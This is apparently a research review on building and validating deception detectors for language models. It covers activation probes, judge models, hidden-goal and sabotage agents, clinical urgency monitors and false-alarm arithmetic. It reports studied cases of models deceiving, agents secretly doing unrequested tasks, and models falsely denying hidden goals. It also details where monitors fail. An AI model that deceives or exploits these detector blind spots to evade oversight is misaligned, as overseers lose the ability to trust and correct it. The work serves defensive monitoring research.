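The probe scored 0.006 for the truth with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

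The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two variables may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, and the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Neither caveat makes the first probe reliable. Testing on more allies would not have exposed the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on conversations with rivals.

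Von Klinski and colleagues found that lie detectors can similarly confuse following instructions with telling the truth. They asked a model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. Seven earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on this test, so they tended to rate the wrong answer in the correct format as more truthful. The one-question probe scored 0.956, but it had ranked answers backwards in other tests.

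They then trained a new probe on simple facts plus questions where the prompt requires the wrong answer. In those questions obedience conflicts with truth, and the labels follow truth. The probe scored 0.980 and 0.976 on the two role-play tests in the earlier table. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is less surprising because they designed the training data with that problem in mind. The added examples worked because the researchers had first decided that the concept they wanted was truth rather than obedience.

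Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

### General and targeted descriptions

If the instruction defines deception, a more specific instruction might give a better detector. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They had Claude write instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and forgery, and 34 pairs that reworded the general contrast. They built the probes with the same recipe and tested them on ten datasets.

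The original general instruction had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but some of that gain is luck because the choice was made after seeing the results.

A fairer test used new examples of each type. The probe for the matching type beat the general probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three probes in 8, compared with about 3 expected if the match made no difference. Using a probe for the specific type therefore helps, though not in every case.

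Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. We would expect the statements to matter less than the instruction in this recipe, because they are the same in both classes and carry no information about deception. The result therefore doesn't show that examples matter little in general.

Another of their results favours labelled examples. When they trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, and no instruction came close on average. The probes had the advantage of training on the same kind of text and could have learned quirks of each dataset, but the gap suggests that the activations contain far more usable information than the instructions capture.

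### Instructed and spontaneous deception

If a deployed model deceived, it would usually do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive or be honest. Others gave it an incentive to deceive but let it choose, and a judge model then sorted the answers.

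A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918 at best, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, far above the chance level of 0.011.

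The gap was much larger when the probe had to classify the type. After training on instructed cases, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It seems to have labelled most of the deception as honest.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports worse results for classifying answers simply as honest or deceptive. Its detectors separated instructed deception from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but their AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Only 4 to 9% of the deceptive test answers were spontaneous, so a single score for the whole test set would have hidden this weakness. Luikham's scenarios contained a deliberate incentive to deceive, which may have left a clearer trace in the activations.

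Both studies suggest that a team should train its detector on examples of spontaneous deception when it can get them. Instructing a model to deceive is a convenient substitute, but a detector trained on those examples can partly track the instruction instead of the deception.

### Probes and judges that read a definition

Instead of using a direction, a team could give a language model the transcript and a written definition. This judge model applies the definition directly, and the team can change the definition by editing a sentence. The main objection is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that checking every conversation with a comparable model could double the cost of running the system, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation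 Probes*, found that probes matched medium-sized judge models with about a millionth of the compute.

Probes can also be more accurate than asking a language model. In 2025, researchers compared probes trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B with asking GPT-4o. On toxic messages, their best probe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.754, compared with 0.544 for GPT-4o. On truthfulness, the scores were close, at 0.909 for the probe and 0.899 for GPT-4o. The probes learned from labelled examples, while GPT-4o was just asked a question, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from reading activations and how much from having training data.

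Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a harder test in October 2026. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled for statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to also do something else. After each step they added a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", with the answer "Yes" or "No", and compared the probes' scores for the two answers.

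The method trains a probe on examples and uses a question in words to specify the behaviour of interest. In the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, changing the question moved the AUROC by at most 0.06, compared with up to 0.33 in the smallest model.

On the largest Qwen model, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks, and the strongest judge reading only the agent's actions had 97.7%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the judge did. The researchers set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, so a deployed monitor might do worse.

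The agents in these tests were following hidden instructions in the system prompt, which the judge could not see. A probe might therefore have had an advantage over the judge because it could detect the instruction. The design partly guards against this, because steps before the agent began its hidden task counted as negatives even though the instruction was already present. Detecting sabotage that an agent begins without instructions would need a separate test.

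A judge is at a greater disadvantage when the text does not contain the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the probe's median AUROC was 90.8%. Asking the model whether it was lying, and comparing how likely it was to admit or deny it, did about as well (91.3%) without a trained probe.

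Their definition leaves out misleading true statements, so even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend. It would flag the statement by Sartre's prisoner, who believed it was false. A team that cares about misleading omissions needs another definition and other examples, however good these numbers are.

### Clinical probes that use both pairs and descriptions

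In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built monitors for questions that cancer patients might send to an AI assistant. They worked with oncologists to write definitions of medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity, each graded from 0 to 2. For the two urgency scales, a language model rewrote harmless queries as more urgent ones on the same topic. They then took the difference between the mean vectors of the high-grade and harmless queries. The vectors came from embedding models, which turn a whole query into one vector. Some of these models also accept a written description of what to look for.

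Two oncologists graded the test queries. The table shows how closely each detector's grades matched the oncologists' on about 90 real queries. The agreement score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Safeguard-20b and GPT-5.4 are judge models that read the definitions.

| Scale | Between oncologists | Single direction | Safeguard-20b | GPT-5.4 |
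|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

For medical urgency, describing the scale to the embedding model raised agreement from 0.21–0.51 to 0.60–0.65. The example pairs stayed the same, so the gain came from the description. For psychological urgency, describing the scale had mixed effects, and a general instruction gave the best result.

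Topic sensitivity also had a careful written definition, but no matched pairs. For 82% of the sensitive queries, the researchers subtracted an average over all the harmless queries, which were mostly administrative. As a result, the topic of a query explained 81% of the variation in the scores. Despite the careful definition, the direction mostly separated medical questions from questions about matters such as appointments.

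The psychological urgency results have two limitations. The search logs contained only two queries at the highest grade, which covers suicidal intent, so agreement on real queries is weak evidence about the most important cases. The researchers also chose the best embedding model and instruction using the real test queries, which inflates the results for the single directions.

### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

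Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest. The detector flags 90 of the first group and 999 of the second, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

Reviewers would read about eleven honest transcripts for every deceptive one they find.

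Real detectors may catch less than this at the same false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the positive cases at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% at one that flagged 2%. If those rates applied to whole transcripts and 1 transcript in 1,000 were a positive case, precision would be about 2% at the first threshold and 3% at the second.

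Now suppose the team flags a transcript only when two such detectors both flag it. If the detectors' errors are independent, the team will flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of deceptive transcripts and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of honest ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so precision rises to 89% while recall falls to 81%.

The result depends on the two detectors making errors independently. If both were trained on transcripts in which deception mostly occurs in sales calls, they will often wrongly flag the same honest sales calls. The table shows the effect if the second detector flags more than 1% of the first one's false alarms, with recall held at 81%.

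| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 45% |
| 50% | 500 | 14% |

Detectors with different names can share most of their errors. In Natarajan and colleagues' study, the scores of six targeted probes, including those for evasion and forgery, correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97. A probe may also share errors with a judge model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes trained on a judge model's labels. If the judge consistently labels harmless security work as an attack, the probe can learn the same error, and checking the probe's results with the same judge will not remove it.

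A low cosine between a word-derived and an example-derived direction does not show that the two detectors' false alarms are independent either, because perpendicular directions can give the same scores. The team has to measure the overlap. On 10,000 honest transcripts, the first detector should raise about 100 false alarms. If the second detector also flags about 1 of those, the independence assumption is reasonable. If it flags 30, the 89% figure is far too optimistic.

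### An acceptance procedure

Before anyone looks at a detector's scores, the team should write down what it wants to catch. Gupta and colleagues recommend a definition of one to three sentences in measurable terms, with a list of similar cases it excludes. For example, a message could count as deceptive if the model has reason to believe that something it states or implies is false, and the recipient has not agreed to the pretence. This definition covers Mary's answer and excludes sarcasm, fiction, rehearsals and honest mistakes.

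This definition can also classify role-play. Gupta and colleagues put the request to speak as a peasant in the user's message, so the user knows about the pretence. Von Klinski and colleagues put the role in the system prompt, which a user of a deployed product may never see. The first case is therefore honest and the second can be deceptive, which matches the label each team chose.

The transcripts must contain enough facts for reviewers to apply the definition. Gupta and colleagues checked a published deception benchmark and found that in 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact needed to tell whether the answer was deceptive.

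The team next needs natural cases from the product it will monitor, none of them used in training. Their length and format should match real use, because the Gemini researchers found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Honest cases are easy to collect, and the team needs many of them, because even if a detector flags none of 3,000, the team can only be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Natural deception is much harder to find. If it occurs in 1 transcript in 1,000, the team would have to review about 100,000 transcripts to collect 100 examples. It will therefore probably need realistic constructed cases as well, and should report the results for them separately.

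Two test sets can show whether the detector has learned the concept of deception or just its vocabulary. The first contains text that mentions deception without being deceptive, such as a news report on fraud, a dictionary entry, or the translation of a lie. The second contains deception that never uses words like "lie" or "trick", such as a true but misleading answer. A detector that flags the first set and misses the second is mostly responding to the topic.

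The team should then measure recall separately for lies, omissions and exaggerations, and for instructed and spontaneous cases, because a detector can have high overall recall and still miss a rare subtype. Recall estimates from small samples are very uncertain. If the detector catches 27 of 30 omissions, its measured recall is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

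Finally, people should read the transcripts on which the word-derived direction, the example-derived direction and a judge given the written definition disagree. If the definition clearly covers a case, the detector that got it wrong needs better examples. If reviewers disagree with each other, the definition needs revising. Řeháček and colleagues found that 100 of the 101 disagreements between oncologists about topic sensitivity were over whether a medical emergency makes a topic sensitive, and they settled them by adding one rule.

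Reviewing disagreements cannot reveal deception that every detector misses. Random checks will rarely find it either. If a detector catches 90% of cases at this base rate, only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged transcripts is deceptive. The team therefore has to keep adding new kinds of constructed deception to the test set, written by people who have not seen the training examples.
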